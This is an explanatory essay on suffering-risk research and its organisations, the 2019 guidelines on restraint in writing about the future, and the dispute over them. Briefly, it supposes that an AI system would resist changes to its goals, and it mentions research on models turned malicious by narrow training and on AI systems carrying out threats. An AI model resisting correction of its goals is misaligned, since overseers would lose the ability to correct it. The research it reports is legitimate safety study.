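# Possible downsides of s-risk research and how researchers try to avoid them

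## What s-risks are and how work on them could do harm

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk that the future will hold suffering on a scale far beyond anything Earth has seen so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016) gives the standard definition: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". A few dozen people study how such events might happen and what people could do now to prevent them. Several of these researchers also worry that their own work could do harm, and they disagree about how to guard against it.

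The definition concerns only the amount of suffering, not how much happiness accompanies it. A future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 miserable ones would have only one miserable being for every ten billion happy ones, but it would still be a realised s-risk. Some people reserve the term for futures worse than human extinction, and the choice of definition greatly affects how likely s-risks seem. In *‘S-risks’*, a September 2022 profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Hilton guesses that worse-than-extinction outcomes are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. He accepts, however, that a future with far more individuals could well contain more suffering than all of Earth's past.

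Tobias Baumann, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, sorted s-risks into three types by how the suffering arises.

- Incidental s-risks are side effects of something else that an agent wants. A spacefaring civilisation might, for example, run enormous numbers of digital minds (minds that exist as software) for the computing work they do, and cause them to suffer in the process.
- Agential s-risks come from agents who mean to cause harm. In an escalating conflict between two powerful AI systems, one might threaten to bring about whatever the other finds worst, and then carry out the threat.
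- Natural s-risks need no agent at all. Wild animals might live and suffer on a great many planets with nobody stepping in to help.

The borders between the types are a little fuzzy. If human settlers had brought those animals to the other planets, Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* would class the case as incidental. The people responsible for an incidental s-risk may know about the suffering and even prefer a painless method, but decline to pay for it. The digital example assumes that software could suffer, which philosophers disagree about.

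As far as anyone knows, nothing on this scale has ever happened, which makes s-risks hard to study. Baumann notes that the field lacks clear feedback loops, since nobody can try a measure, see how it changes the number of s-risks, and adjust. The nearest precedent DiGiovanni offers is factory farming. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion a year. Industrial technology plausibly improved the average human life while multiplying the suffering of other animals, and much of the worry about s-risks is that space settlement and advanced AI could repeat this pattern on a far larger scale.

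### Why people work on s-risks

The usual argument for prioritizing s-risks has three premises: people should focus on influencing the long-term future, preventing intense suffering should be one of their most important aims in doing so, and the best way to prevent it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes, since some futures could be far worse than typical ones.

The premise about the future is a form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, partly because so many beings may live then. It combines a moral claim, that those beings matter, with a factual one, that people today can predictably help them. The factual claim is easier to challenge. Philosophers call it cluelessness when people cannot tell whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad in expectation, and attempts to steer events centuries ahead seem likely to face this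 problem.

DiGiovanni's answer relies on what Greaves and MacAskill call persistent states, which the world stays in for a very long time once it enters them. Suppose two such states are possible in the near future and one is much more prone to s-risks. Someone who wants to reduce s-risks then only has to predict which state an action makes more likely, and can ignore most of what happens in later centuries. Advanced AI matters here because an AI system that judges every plan by its present goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing those goals. The first system to outcompete its rivals might therefore fix the course of events permanently. The answer depends on being able to tell which persistent states are dangerous, which DiGiovanni concedes may still be very hard.

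The premise about suffering appeals most to people who hold suffering-focused ethical views, which give preventing suffering priority over other aims. These views differ in how strong the priority is. On a weighted view, suffering counts for more than happiness. If the weight is a hundred, an act that adds one unit of suffering is acceptable only if it also adds at least a hundred units of happiness. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for a net increase in the worst kinds of suffering. Negative utilitarians, who hold the most extreme of these views, believe that only reducing suffering matters, or that it always comes first.

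Outsiders often treat negative utilitarianism as the only suffering-focused view. This matters for the dangers of s-risk research because the most alarming objections are aimed at negative utilitarianism in particular. According to the best known, the world destruction argument, if only suffering counts, then killing everyone painlessly would seem to be good, since it would end all suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists as an open question how far such objections apply to other suffering-focused views. It points to the philosophers Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld, who hold pluralist views of this kind, and asks how concern for suffering can be combined with respect for consent or with firm limits on what one person may do to another.

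A person can reject all of these views and still want to reduce s-risks. Someone might accept only the Asymmetry, the idea that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. This counts heavily against creating vast numbers of miserable beings, though it doesn't rank relieving pain above making existing people happier. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might favour s-risk reduction because nearly every theory condemns extreme suffering, whereas theories disagree about what makes a future good. A practical argument requires no special moral view. So few people work on s-risks that the best opportunities may still be open, and avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than bringing about a utopia, which requires many things to go right at once.

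These arguments have limits. A classical utilitarian, who gives happiness and suffering equal weight, may reasonably put human survival first if s-risks are improbable enough and the future looks good on the whole. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty also favours preventing extinction, because survivors would have time to work out what matters and act on it. DiGiovanni replies that this time for reflection may never come, because settlers may spread to distant stars too early to coordinate or AI systems may take control from humans. The practical argument is also weaker than it looks, since people with different motives already do some of the relevant work. For instance, reducing political polarisation might lower s-risks, and many people who have never heard of s-risks are trying to do it.

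### The organisations and what they do

Two small charities do much of the work on s-risks. The older is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in London, which volunteers started in July 2013. According to its *Transparency* page, it began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. CLR spent $28,422 in 2014. It was called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020. CLR moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF stopped operating in 2025. CLR's institutional funders include Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

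A funding shortfall forced the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) to operate on a much smaller budget in 2023. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, and its research director left that August to work on other long-term priorities. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR sought $400,000 to meet its target budget for 2026 and hire more people. By November 2026, its *Team* page listed nine staff, four research affiliates and eight summer fellows for the year.

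Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry. It runs on much less money. In a fundraising post, CRS (2025) gave its usual yearly budget as about $125,000. A co-founder explained in the comments that this could pay for seven people because many worked part-time, adding up to about five full-time positions, and the co-founder took no regular salary. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) set a goal of $200,000 for 2026. Individual donors had supplied all of CRS's funding until then, and it was also looking into applying for outside funding. In mid-2026, CRS's *Team* page again listed seven people, plus two advisers.

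In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked explicitly on s-risks. The two charities now account for about twenty, or nearly thirty with CLR's summer fellows, so the estimate still looks plausible if we allow for people elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. The s-risk field is also closely knit. Baumann is a CLR trustee, and the essayist Brian Tomasik advises both organisations. Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR and later Macroscopic Ventures, which helps fund CLR.

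These people mostly do research. CLR's experimental team studies why language models sometimes take on malicious personas. It collaborated on the original paper about emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it malicious much more generally. It then led work on a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers explicitly instruct the model to show the unwanted behaviour during training, so that it is less likely to do so later without being told to. The team has also tested whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful.

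CLR's conceptual researchers work on conflict between AI systems, and in particular on safe Pareto improvements. These are changes to how parties bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been otherwise. One proposal is to make an AI system care about something harmless, called a surrogate goal, so that an extortionist will threaten that instead of what really matters. If the threat is carried out, much less is lost. CLR has started drafting policies on safe Pareto improvements to propose to AI companies.

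The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also makes grants through the CLR Fund. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) does more advocacy. It publishes books and a Substack newsletter, and argues for moral circle expansion, the effort to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, such as animals and digital minds. Both organisations train newcomers. CRS opened applications for its second online fellowship, a six-week programme starting in February 2026.

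### How the work could do harm

S-risk research is a small field, but it could still do a great deal of harm if it led a single reader to violence or a large AI company to adopt a mistaken policy. It could do harm in six main ways.

- A reader who concludes that the future will be mostly misery could turn to violence to prevent it, a danger that guidelines for writers tried to forestall in 2019.
- A malicious person could use a detailed description of a worst case as a plan, or as material for threats.
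- A measure against s-risks could backfire and increase suffering, for instance through a near miss, in which an attempt to give an AI good values almost succeeds and the result is far worse than plain failure.
- Gloomy talk about the future could alienate people whose help the field needs, which is one reason to follow Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, in working for less suffering without opposing other people's hopes for space.
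- Time and money that go to remote catastrophes cannot go to anything else, an opportunity cost that Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs together with the chance that reducing one risk raises another.
- Researchers who spend years thinking about extreme suffering could come under severe strain, and Vinding's book *Compassionate Purpose* (2026) takes up the personal challenges of such work.

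A precaution against one of these harms can make another worse. Keeping quiet about worst cases may avoid giving ideas to a malicious reader, but it also means fewer outsiders can notice that a proposed measure would backfire.

S-risk organisations have written a good deal about how their work could backfire. CRS's list of open research questions includes how to ensure that efforts against s-risks do not inadvertently increase them. It also asks how moral circle expansion could backfire, whether a better understanding of game theory might have unforeseen harmful uses, and what could set off a permanent backlash against the movement to reduce suffering. Another question is how suffering-focused ethics can avoid becoming "an accidentally harmful intellectual monoculture", which is a fair question because the same few names recur in the field.

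DiGiovanni suggests that narrowly targeted measures, such as research on AI designs less prone to destructive conflict, may be safer than broad ones, such as spreading new moral norms, because they disturb fewer things at once. But broad measures could improve a wider range of futures. 80,000 Hours sees the uncertainty as a reason to understand the area well before trying to achieve anything substantive in it.

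CLR has built decision tools to judge whether a measure would reduce s-risks or make things worse, and it applies them to its own projects. It has studied when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine those improvements. Much of that research remains unpublished.

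## The case for restraint in writing about future suffering

The fullest defence of holding back comes from guidelines that the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote in 2019, when it still ran the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) under its old name, the Foundational Research Institute. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) argue that bleak writing about the future could lead a few readers to think human extinction would be good, and to try to bring it about. The "astronomical stakes" are the vast amounts of happiness and suffering that the future might hold. The guidelines were written for people who put reducing long-term suffering first within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to help others as much as possible.

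Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus wrote the first version in March 2019 and last revised it that September. Its companion, Nick Beckstead's *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019), addressed organisations that write mainly about human extinction and other threats to humanity's long-term prospects. Beckstead worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder that granted EAF $1 million in July 2019. The two documents amounted to an exchange in which people worried about suffering would take more care with pessimism, and people worried about extinction would pay more attention to how a surviving civilisation could go wrong.

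### The beliefs behind the worry

Vollmer and colleagues worried about a combination of three beliefs, which they call NNT, rather than about pessimism alone. They thought people become much more likely to do harm when they hold all three.

- **N**egative future: on its current path, human civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
- **N**aive consequentialist unilateralism: a person should always do whatever has the best expected results by their own lights, even if common-sense rules forbid it and most other people object.
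- **T**aking ideas seriously: it is good to take one's own beliefs and goals literally and to look for creative, unconventional ways of acting on them.

Each of the three beliefs does little harm by itself. A pessimist who respects other people's wishes may write pessimistic books or give money to animal charities. A unilateralist who expects a very good future has strong reason to protect it. And many people accept alarming conclusions in a philosophy seminar without changing how they live. But someone who holds all three beliefs thinks that the future is worse than nothing, that other people's objections don't matter, and that it is right to act on such a conclusion. Even this person may never hurt anyone, according to the paper, because other beliefs matter too.

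EAF decided not to discourage the habit of taking ideas seriously, because it is a core idea of effective altruism. The same habit leads people to give away a tenth of their income after learning how cheaply a malaria net can save a life. EAF already discouraged naive unilateralism and planned to continue. But some people would still be naive unilateralists, and EAF's work on s-risks might convince them that the future will be bad. So EAF also wanted to do less to promote that belief. This reasoning holds even if the belief is true.

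Suppose, to use invented numbers, that writing on s-risks convinces 10,000 readers that the future will be bad on balance, that one in a hundred of them is a naive unilateralist, and that one in ten of those acts literally on what they believe. Ten people then meet all three conditions. Halving either the number of convinced readers or the share of unilateralists cuts the ten to five, and halving both leaves two or three. The real danger may be greater than this calculation suggests, because a reader who comes to believe something so bleak from a philosophical essay probably already takes ideas seriously.

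The belief that the future will be bad depends on values as well as facts. According to Vollmer and colleagues, most researchers who focus on reducing suffering think the long-term future will be very positive "on empirical grounds", which presumably means these researchers expect far more happiness than suffering. The paper cites no survey to support this claim. If the claim is right, the disagreement is mostly about how much suffering should count. Suppose happiness will exceed suffering by fifty to one. A classical utilitarian will call that future very good, and someone who gives suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness will call it bad, though they agree on every fact. Vollmer and colleagues conclude that the best case for working on s-risks rests either on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people do the work.

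### Why restraint might be worth it

Part of the case is about harm to people with other values. Many effective altruists want the future to be as good as possible, and someone with the NNT beliefs might try to obstruct their work. Vollmer and colleagues therefore consider it uncooperative to promote those beliefs. They find support for cooperation in common sense, Kantian ethics, the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit and decision theory. One of their arguments is that a person who helps others achieve their aims makes it more likely that similar agents elsewhere in the universe are doing the same. They take no position on whether arguing publicly for one's moral views is uncooperative in general. They are mainly concerned about harmful action by individuals who have decided to ignore everybody else.

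The authors think that even a strict negative utilitarian, who might care little about other people's values, has reason for restraint. An attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, and could well increase suffering. For instance, a catastrophe that killed most people might leave the survivors in a poorer and more violent world. The authors also expect that mistrust would shut suffering-focused researchers out of the most valuable professional networks and out of work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Talented recruits and large donors would stay away, and if the public came to despise the group, its work would end.

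The last reason for restraint is that cooperation could bring benefits. EAF expected regular joint research retreats with leading alignment researchers, better access to donors and recruits, and advice from senior people in the field. It had already commented on other organisations' drafts to make sure they reflected concerns about suffering. These benefits depend on the other groups reciprocating. The authors thought many of their recommendations were worth following even if no one did, because careful writing would also protect the reputation of people who work on suffering.

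For a reader tempted by violence, I would stress the likelihood of failure above the other reasons, because it appeals to that reader's own aims.

The reputational arguments are weaker in one respect, because they would count just as much against a true and important conclusion that funders disliked.

### The advice to writers

The guidelines were meant to cover every kind of public communication, including personal blogs, social media, books, talks and scholarly publications. Knutsson, a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute who first saw the guidelines that July, understood them to be binding on anyone EAF employed or funded (Knutsson 2019). By this account, EAF revised the text after Knutsson criticised it, so the September version may be milder than the original.

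The most demanding of the four recommendations is to avoid leading readers to contemplate causing extinction. Writers should ask whether anyone could finish the text thinking it might be good to end humanity or disrupt efforts to protect it. They should also consider how other people might distort the idea when they repeat it. A text is especially risky if it praises such acts, draws attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggests a method. If one of these ideas is central to the text, Vollmer and colleagues encourage the writer to reconsider publishing it. If a reader could merely infer the idea, the writer should try to make that less likely.

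They would generally rather see articles about practical ways to reduce s-risks, with no mention of how the future could be bad overall. They reason that many articles on the theoretical questions already exist, so another would add little. But if a reader can already find a dozen arguments that the future will be bad, one more also adds little danger. The advice makes most sense for a text that is unusually persuasive, or that would reach people who would never have looked for the existing articles.

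Researchers can also share a sensitive text among themselves as a Google Doc or PDF instead of posting it publicly online. Proponents of this approach believed that it preserves many of the benefits "without the risks", and reported that EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way. This seems to understate the risks, since any recipient can forward a PDF.

The second recommendation is that writers who still want to discuss the fundamental questions do so in a balanced way, going beyond academic norms to include some of the best arguments against their own position. Where appropriate, they should mention that many effective altruists accept those arguments. The authors suggest readings, such as the philosopher Theron Pummer on why nonexistence might be worse than a good life, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano on why the future might be good. They also encourage writers to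 stress moral uncertainty. For writing about present-day suffering, they suggest talking about quality of life, or about how everyone agrees that suffering is bad, instead of naming suffering-focused views.

Writers should also promote cooperation and compromise. They can discuss moral trade, in which people with different values each give way on something that matters less to them in return for something that matters more. They can also acknowledge that preventing extinction and helping civilisation flourish are other ways to improve the long-term future. The authors hoped that this courtesy would encourage others to write about reducing s-risks.

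The remaining recommendation is to put vivid descriptions of suffering and dystopian futures in context. Such descriptions may lead readers to make rash decisions and to overestimate how likely particular outcomes are. Writers should therefore use them only where the main point requires it, and add suitable caveats.

A checklist turns this advice into steps. Before starting, a writer should consider whether a more practical topic would achieve most of the same good, and whether the new text adds enough to justify its risks. Another suggestion is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree write something together. Before publishing, the writer should "model your least sophisticated reader" and ask whether that person could conclude that the future is worse than the writer believes, or that increasing the risk of extinction would be right. The writer should also check that the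 text treats other views fairly, and consider asking people who hold those views for comments. Vollmer and Gloor also offered to read drafts.

The test of the least sophisticated reader is severe, because almost any honest description of a worst case will fail it if the imagined reader is careless enough. The test comes with no guidance on how to weigh that reader against the many who would learn something useful, so writers have to use their own judgement.

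The advice is firm that nobody has to lie or distort their views. A writer can report that an opposing view is popular and plausible without endorsing it. If cooperation and honesty conflict and the writer can't resolve the conflict, honesty takes priority. Writers can still leave a lot unsaid. For example, a writer can follow the advice without lying by discussing only practical measures and never mentioning that they expect the future to be bad.

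### A bleak paragraph, before and after

Suppose someone drafts this opening for a blog post:

> The future will almost certainly hold more misery than joy. Our descendants will run trillions of digital minds as slaves, and each one will scream for centuries with no way to die. People who work to prevent human extinction are working to make this happen. Anyone who truly cares about suffering should ask whether humanity ought to survive at all.

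The last sentence is the most serious problem because it invites readers to contemplate extinction. Under the guidelines, the writer should reconsider publishing at all if the rest of the post builds towards it. The sentence about people who work to prevent extinction portrays potential allies as enemies. The screaming minds, included for effect, make one speculative scenario feel like a forecast. If the writer actually thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that misery will exceed joy, "almost certainly" would leave readers more pessimistic than the writer is, which is one of the outcomes the checklist is meant to catch.

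A version in the spirit of the guidelines might read:

Future societies may run very large numbers of digital minds. Nobody yet knows whether software can suffer, but if it can, carelessness could cause suffering on an enormous scale. Still, many people expect the long-term future to go well. AI developers could lower the risk by looking for signs of distress in their systems and agreeing in advance what to do if they find any. People who work to prevent extinction also have reason to support this, since they want the future to be worth living in.

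This paragraph is better because it is more accurate about the digital minds and gives readers something to do. However, it hides the writer's opinion that the future will probably be bad. A writer who wants to state that opinion could follow the advice about balance instead. The post would then put the chance of a bad future at 60 per cent, give the strongest reasons for thinking otherwise, and explain why even a convinced pessimist should reject violence.

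The franker version may be safer for some readers. Someone who has already reached the bleak conclusion elsewhere will find no argument in the practical paragraph against acting alone on it. Leaving out the belief in a negative future does not weaken naive unilateralism, which the authors also wanted to discourage.

### What the other side agreed to do

Beckstead asked writers who focus on extinction to acknowledge that the future could go badly even if humanity survives. It might contain great suffering because of flawed cultures, AI alignment failures, conflict involving advanced AI systems, or a single world power with bad principles. Readers shouldn't conclude that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that a surviving civilisation is bound to flourish. Writers could also mention other ways to improve the future, such as preventing AI arms races.

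They were also to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average, or that it is very valuable for many flourishing future generations to exist rather than none.

EAF cared most about its request that writers describe ways of reducing astronomical harms, so Beckstead put it in bold. The request applied only if writers were comfortable with it, thought it plausibly helpful, and followed EAF's guidelines, and if the audience was likely to be receptive. For especially influential texts on longtermism, writers were also asked to consider getting comments from someone familiar with s-risks.

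Like EAF, Beckstead gave truth priority over cooperation, but he also spelled out what that excludes. In his view, writers should not overstate how plausible they find an idea, give space to hypotheses they consider too implausible to discuss, cite work that doesn't deserve it, or support proposals they find unpromising.

These guidelines had a lot of influential support for a field of a few dozen people. Five organisations endorsed them: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy. So did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and the researcher Carl Shulman.

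Extinction-focused writers agreed to say more about a problem that most of them already had reason to care about, since anyone who wants a good future should worry about a terrible one. EAF asked suffering-focused writers to say less about a conclusion that some of them considered true and important. Whether this exchange was fair to suffering-focused writers depends on their goals. Those who mainly want more research on s-risks gained a good deal, while those who mainly want to change people's minds about the value of the future gave up much more.

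### The line against violence

In almost identical passages, both documents draw a "bright line" against violent acts that plainly and seriously breach what they call common sense ethics, the principles that forbid acts almost everyone considers wrong, including certain kinds of deception, promise-breaking, harassment and violence. Both acknowledge uncertainty about exactly which acts belong on the list and what makes them wrong. An act crosses the line only if it is plainly wrong, severe and violent. A simple test is whether one would expect it to be illegal.

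Beckstead discussed several cases, which EAF reprinted. Someone who robs a bank at gunpoint to give the money to a noble cause clearly crosses the line. A harder case is an animal welfare activist who breaks into a factory farm to rescue hens, is attacked by a guard, and severely injures the guard in self-defence. This is violent, severe and illegal, but it doesn't cross the line because people might disagree about whether it was wrong. Beckstead adds that many acts that don't cross the line are still wrong, and that the community should strongly discourage them.

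The authors accept that someone might argue for violence as part of the best plan for reducing s-risks. They find such claims highly dubious, and they say that people who commit or advocate such violence are not welcome in the effective altruism community, whatever the merits of the argument. EAF asked readers to report such people to Vollmer. It also wanted to hear early about anyone seriously considering violence, though talking about it would not by itself be grounds for exclusion. At the time, EAF knew of no specific instances of wrongful aggression.

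A fixed rule against violence makes sense as a response to naive unilateralism. People who judge every act by their own estimate of its results may eventually find a case where violence seems best, and under the rule they should not trust that estimate. But exclusion from the community can deter only people who value their place in it. A stranger who finds a blog post has no place to lose, which is one reason to be careful about the post itself.

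### What became of the guidelines

EAF made both documents public at the end of 2019 and planned to reassess their costs and benefits a year later. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said it had postponed the reassessment by a few months. The reassessment was still outstanding a year later, when CLR wrote in its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* that staff had not been able to give it as much attention as they wanted. CLR had talked to Open Philanthropy and extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. Staff planned a more thorough reassessment that year, after which they might try to reach a wider audience through podcasts, forum posts and public talks.

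There appears to be no public record that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) completed the reassessment, or that it renewed or dropped the commitment after 2022. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* doesn't mention the guidelines, but it does show that the caution behind them persisted. Staff thought raising the salience of s-risks could be harmful, and left much of their research unpublished for that reason. Their care in communicating also limited their outreach. They had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors that year, but expected the community's growth to stop speeding up unless they found a suitable way to reach more people at once.

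Later documents are no more informative. Clifton, who became CLR's executive director in 2023, reviewed that year without mentioning the guidelines, and noted that most of the work on safe Pareto improvements and related problems was not public. The trustees named three key risks in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2023): uncertainty about research strategy, losing staff and losing funding. They did not include harm from public writing, even though Vollmer and Torges were both on the board by then. This is only weak evidence that the policy had lapsed, because the trustees were listing threats to the charity's ability to do its work, not every way its work might do harm.

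In 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave its goal as reducing the worst risks of astronomical suffering. In 2026 the mission statement on its *About us* page refers instead to worst-case risks from advanced AI, and the page mentions suffering only under the charity's values. CLR's *2025 Plans* devotes most of the staff's research effort to "externally legible" experiments on language models, partly to make it easier to work with AI companies. These changes fit the old advice to write about practical measures and leave out how bad the future could be, but the wish to work with AI companies would explain them just as well.

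The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still promises "a strong focus on cooperation" on its *About us* page. The 2019 guidelines aren't mentioned there or on the transparency page that CLR updated in October 2026. It is not publicly known whether the guidelines still apply to CLR's staff and grantees.

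## The case for open argument about pessimistic views

Norms of restraint can also do harm if they discourage people from examining ideas that may be true. Simon Knutsson, a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), has made this objection most forcefully. When he criticised the guidelines in 2019, he was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University. He believed good research depends on the freedom to pursue ideas and debate them. He thought a few people with money and connections had begun to decide in private what others should write about the value of the future.

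### The dispute of 2019

The dispute involved one of Knutsson's papers, which defends negative utilitarianism against the accusation that it favours destroying the world. He began the paper while working for FRI and posted a draft online in September 2017, well before the guidelines existed. The philosophy journal *Inquiry* accepted it on 18 July 2019.

On the same day, Stefan Torges, co-executive director of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), sent Knutsson both sets of guidelines, neither of which was public. In the covering message, quoted in Knutsson (2019), Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and accepted that EAF would now do less to promote pessimism about the future and concern about s-risks. In return, more widely read authors would take EAF's concerns into account. EAF had already commented on material for 80,000 Hours and on a forthcoming book by Toby Ord,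 and Torges expected both sides to gain.

On 26 July, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of the accepted paper, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him. Torges also asked whether he could tell "Nick", presumably Nick Beckstead, that Knutsson felt unable to endorse the guidelines because he was an academic. Torges compared this to the reservations of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Knutsson agreed, but said it was only part of his reason. Three days later he proposed that FRI take him off its website, and he ended his affiliation.

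That same month, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded EAF $1 million over two years. Beckstead, who had written the companion guidelines, was one of the two staff members who investigated the grant. The grant averaged $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000.

*Inquiry* published the paper online on 29 August with its title unchanged. A week later, richard_ngo (2019) quoted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?* and asked utilitarians for their reactions. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other co-executive director, told Knutsson that he had spoken to the poster beforehand. According to Knutsson, Vollmer also said he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing.

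Knutsson published his essay on 16 October and then wrote to both organisations. He asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant had depended on the guidelines, whether Beckstead had influenced them, and whether it had tried to shape what other grantees wrote about ethics. A communications officer replied twice, and according to Knutsson's summary, Open Philanthropy had nothing to add beyond its grant page either time.

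EAF was not forthcoming either. Knutsson asked Torges who had chosen the recommended readings and requested the July text, which he thought might have urged writers more strongly to cite certain works. Torges replied that he couldn't share further information and later, according to Knutsson, that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. EAF published both sets of guidelines that December.

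### What is documented and what Knutsson infers

The grant and the guidelines are linked by more than their dates. Open Philanthropy wrote in its grant announcement, *Effective Altruism Foundation* (2019), that it had felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work and thought speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share.

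In its review of 2019, EAF wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. We can therefore be fairly confident that the funder wanted more careful writing and that EAF thought the guidelines would help raise money.

There is much less evidence of an explicit bargain. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also says he was told, in essence, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them. Both claims rest on his recollection of private conversations. EAF wrote its first version in March, four months before the grant. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) say in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, the text that circulated privately in September, that Beckstead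 wrote his guidelines in response to EAF's. This timing doesn't settle whether EAF acted entirely on its own initiative or knew what a potential funder hoped to see.

Knutsson's claims about motive go further than his evidence. He doubts that fear of violence was the whole reason for the guidelines, because Beckstead, Ord, William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom had all done a lot to promote consequentialist theories, which judge acts only by their results. A standard objection to these theories is that they would permit killing whenever it had the best results. He suspects that these philosophers mainly feared killing that would prevent a vast and valuable future. He also suggests that Beckstead may have seen the grant as a chance to spread his own ethical priorities and suppress competing ones.

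No published document shows this. Someone who sincerely feared violence would have had reason to write the same guidelines, and could also have disliked pessimism. Knutsson says he lacks conclusive evidence for every problem he raises, and he doesn't attribute malicious intent to anyone at EAF. He mostly didn't ask the people he criticised for comment before publishing, partly because he feared for his safety, and he later apologised for misreading a message that an unrelated accusation was based on. The dated messages he quotes deserve much more weight than his guesses about what people wanted.

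### The world destruction argument

Critics of strict negative utilitarianism object that it implies anyone who could painlessly kill everyone would have a duty to do so. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in 1955 against his own moral theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Many philosophers who repeat the objection prefer classical utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness minus suffering. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) replies that classical utilitarianism has an equally disturbing implication.

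To see how, suppose that someone very powerful can choose among three futures. The numbers are invented, and the killing is painless.

| Choice | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and put a larger population in their place | 200 | 130 | 70 |

In some situations, classical utilitarianism requires killing everyone and negative utilitarianism does not. When the options are to leave everyone alive, kill and replace them, or kill them and leave the world empty, both theories require killing. A negative utilitarian must choose the empty world because it contains no suffering, and a classical utilitarian must replace everyone because that raises total happiness minus suffering from 60 to 70. If an empty world is not an option, the classical utilitarian must still kill everyone,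 but the negative utilitarian must leave them alive because replacing them would raise suffering from 40 to 130.

In more extreme cases, negative utilitarianism seems to require ending a paradise where someone will one day have a mild headache, and classical utilitarianism seems to require killing everyone in a paradise without suffering if their replacements would be slightly happier in total. A classical utilitarian also has to prefer an empty world to letting things continue if the future will contain more suffering than happiness. Either kind of utilitarian could therefore come to favour extinction if they believe the future will be bad.

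Knutsson argues that none of the several utilitarian replies to objections like these works better for the classical theory. One reply is to accept the conclusion and say that the killing would not be so terrible. The classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written favourably about humanity making way for happier successors, but not, as far as Knutsson knows, about killing anyone for that purpose. Knutsson thinks that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when someone puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker. Creating extra happiness seems to him a much weaker excuse. The contrast is fair, but the examples give it limited support, since most of the people who would die in a world destruction case threaten nobody and want to live.

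Utilitarians can also reply that killing everyone would never have the best results in practice. Knutsson finds many reasons for negative utilitarians to say this. If only humans died, more wild animals might live and suffer in their place, with nobody left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth ended, beings capable of suffering could evolve again. An AI system that wiped out humanity might go on to create far more suffering elsewhere. Classical utilitarians have to worry that a failed attempt at replacement would destroy an enormously valuable future. Both kinds of utilitarian have strong reasons to cooperate with people who have other values. Knutsson guesses that killing everyone is about equally likely to become the best option under either theory, though he doesn't claim to have settled this.

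A subtler defence is that people get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating the consequences each time, so a good utilitarian would develop a character that rules out mass killing. Knutsson answers that the theory would still count the killing as right whenever it had the best results. Negative utilitarians can also use this defence.

He concludes only that world destruction cases are not a reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. Anyone who thinks that killing everybody would be wrong whatever the results can still reject both.

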